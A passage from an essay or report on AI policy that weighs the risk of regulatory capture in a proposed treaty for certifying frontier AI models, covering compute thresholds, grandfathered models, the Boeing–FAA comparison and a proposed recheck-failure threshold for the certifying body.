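As Stigler's theory would predict, a rich developer may welcome reviews that a new company can't afford. The usual remedy is to exempt systems that are too weak to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues' draft requires no permission for training runs below 10^22 operations, and it lets the technical body make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Central funding would also help if developers paid according to their income rather than the cost of their own review.

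Existing systems are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each. Under the draft, people could keep using these models, with limits on further training, but nobody could train a new one of that size. Companies that already had such models would keep products that their competitors were forbidden to match. The distinction has a safety reason, since developers have openly released many of these models and nobody can recall them, but it still gives the owners of the rest a commercial advantage.

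Boeing benefited for decades from amending an old certificate when a new competitor would have had to meet newer rules. A certification treaty could prevent much of this advantage by requiring companies to submit their existing frontier systems to the current standard within a fixed period. This would be expensive and unpopular, but leading developers' reactions would help show whether they wanted certification for safety, since a company that did should be willing to have its own most profitable model assessed first.

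OpenAI has a fair counterargument. A News reports that the company says it accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing work on its most capable models, and that it wants common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind careless ones. Companies that are already careful will naturally favor a standard that removes the advantage of carelessness. To help show whether a standard has this effect or just excludes new developers, the treaty body could publish how often it refuses established and new developers, and recheck some of its refusals as well as its passes. With only a handful of applicants a year, though, the figures might take many years to show a pattern.

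### Does the danger of capture count against all regulation?

According to Carpenter and Moss, most captured regulation is still better than none. If so, the risk of capture does not by itself justify having no certifier. Opponents of any rule can say that industry will capture whoever enforces it, and an AI developer that wants no certifier could cite the history of Boeing and the FAA as its best evidence.

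That reply is weaker for a treaty that forbids dangerous systems until someone certifies them. Under such a treaty, though, the fear of capture is a reason to keep the prohibition or replace certificates with a capability cap, not a reason to let developers release whatever they like. A company that objects to a corruptible certifier should be asked whether it would accept the cap instead.

Critics also need a way to show that capture has happened. Regular independent rechecks would give them one if the treaty body had to publish how many of its verdicts failed. The members could agree in advance that the body must stop issuing certificates if more than, say, 2 per cent of its passes failed a recheck in any year. The treaty's limits would stay in force while the members repaired the body. A state or developer that wanted certificates to continue would then have a reason to keep the certifier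 honest. It would also have a reason to corrupt the rechecks, so the people who do them should answer to someone else. The rule would work better for common faults than for rare catastrophic ones, since a body that issues ten certificates a year could miss a one-in-100 danger for a long time without exceeding the 2 per cent threshold.
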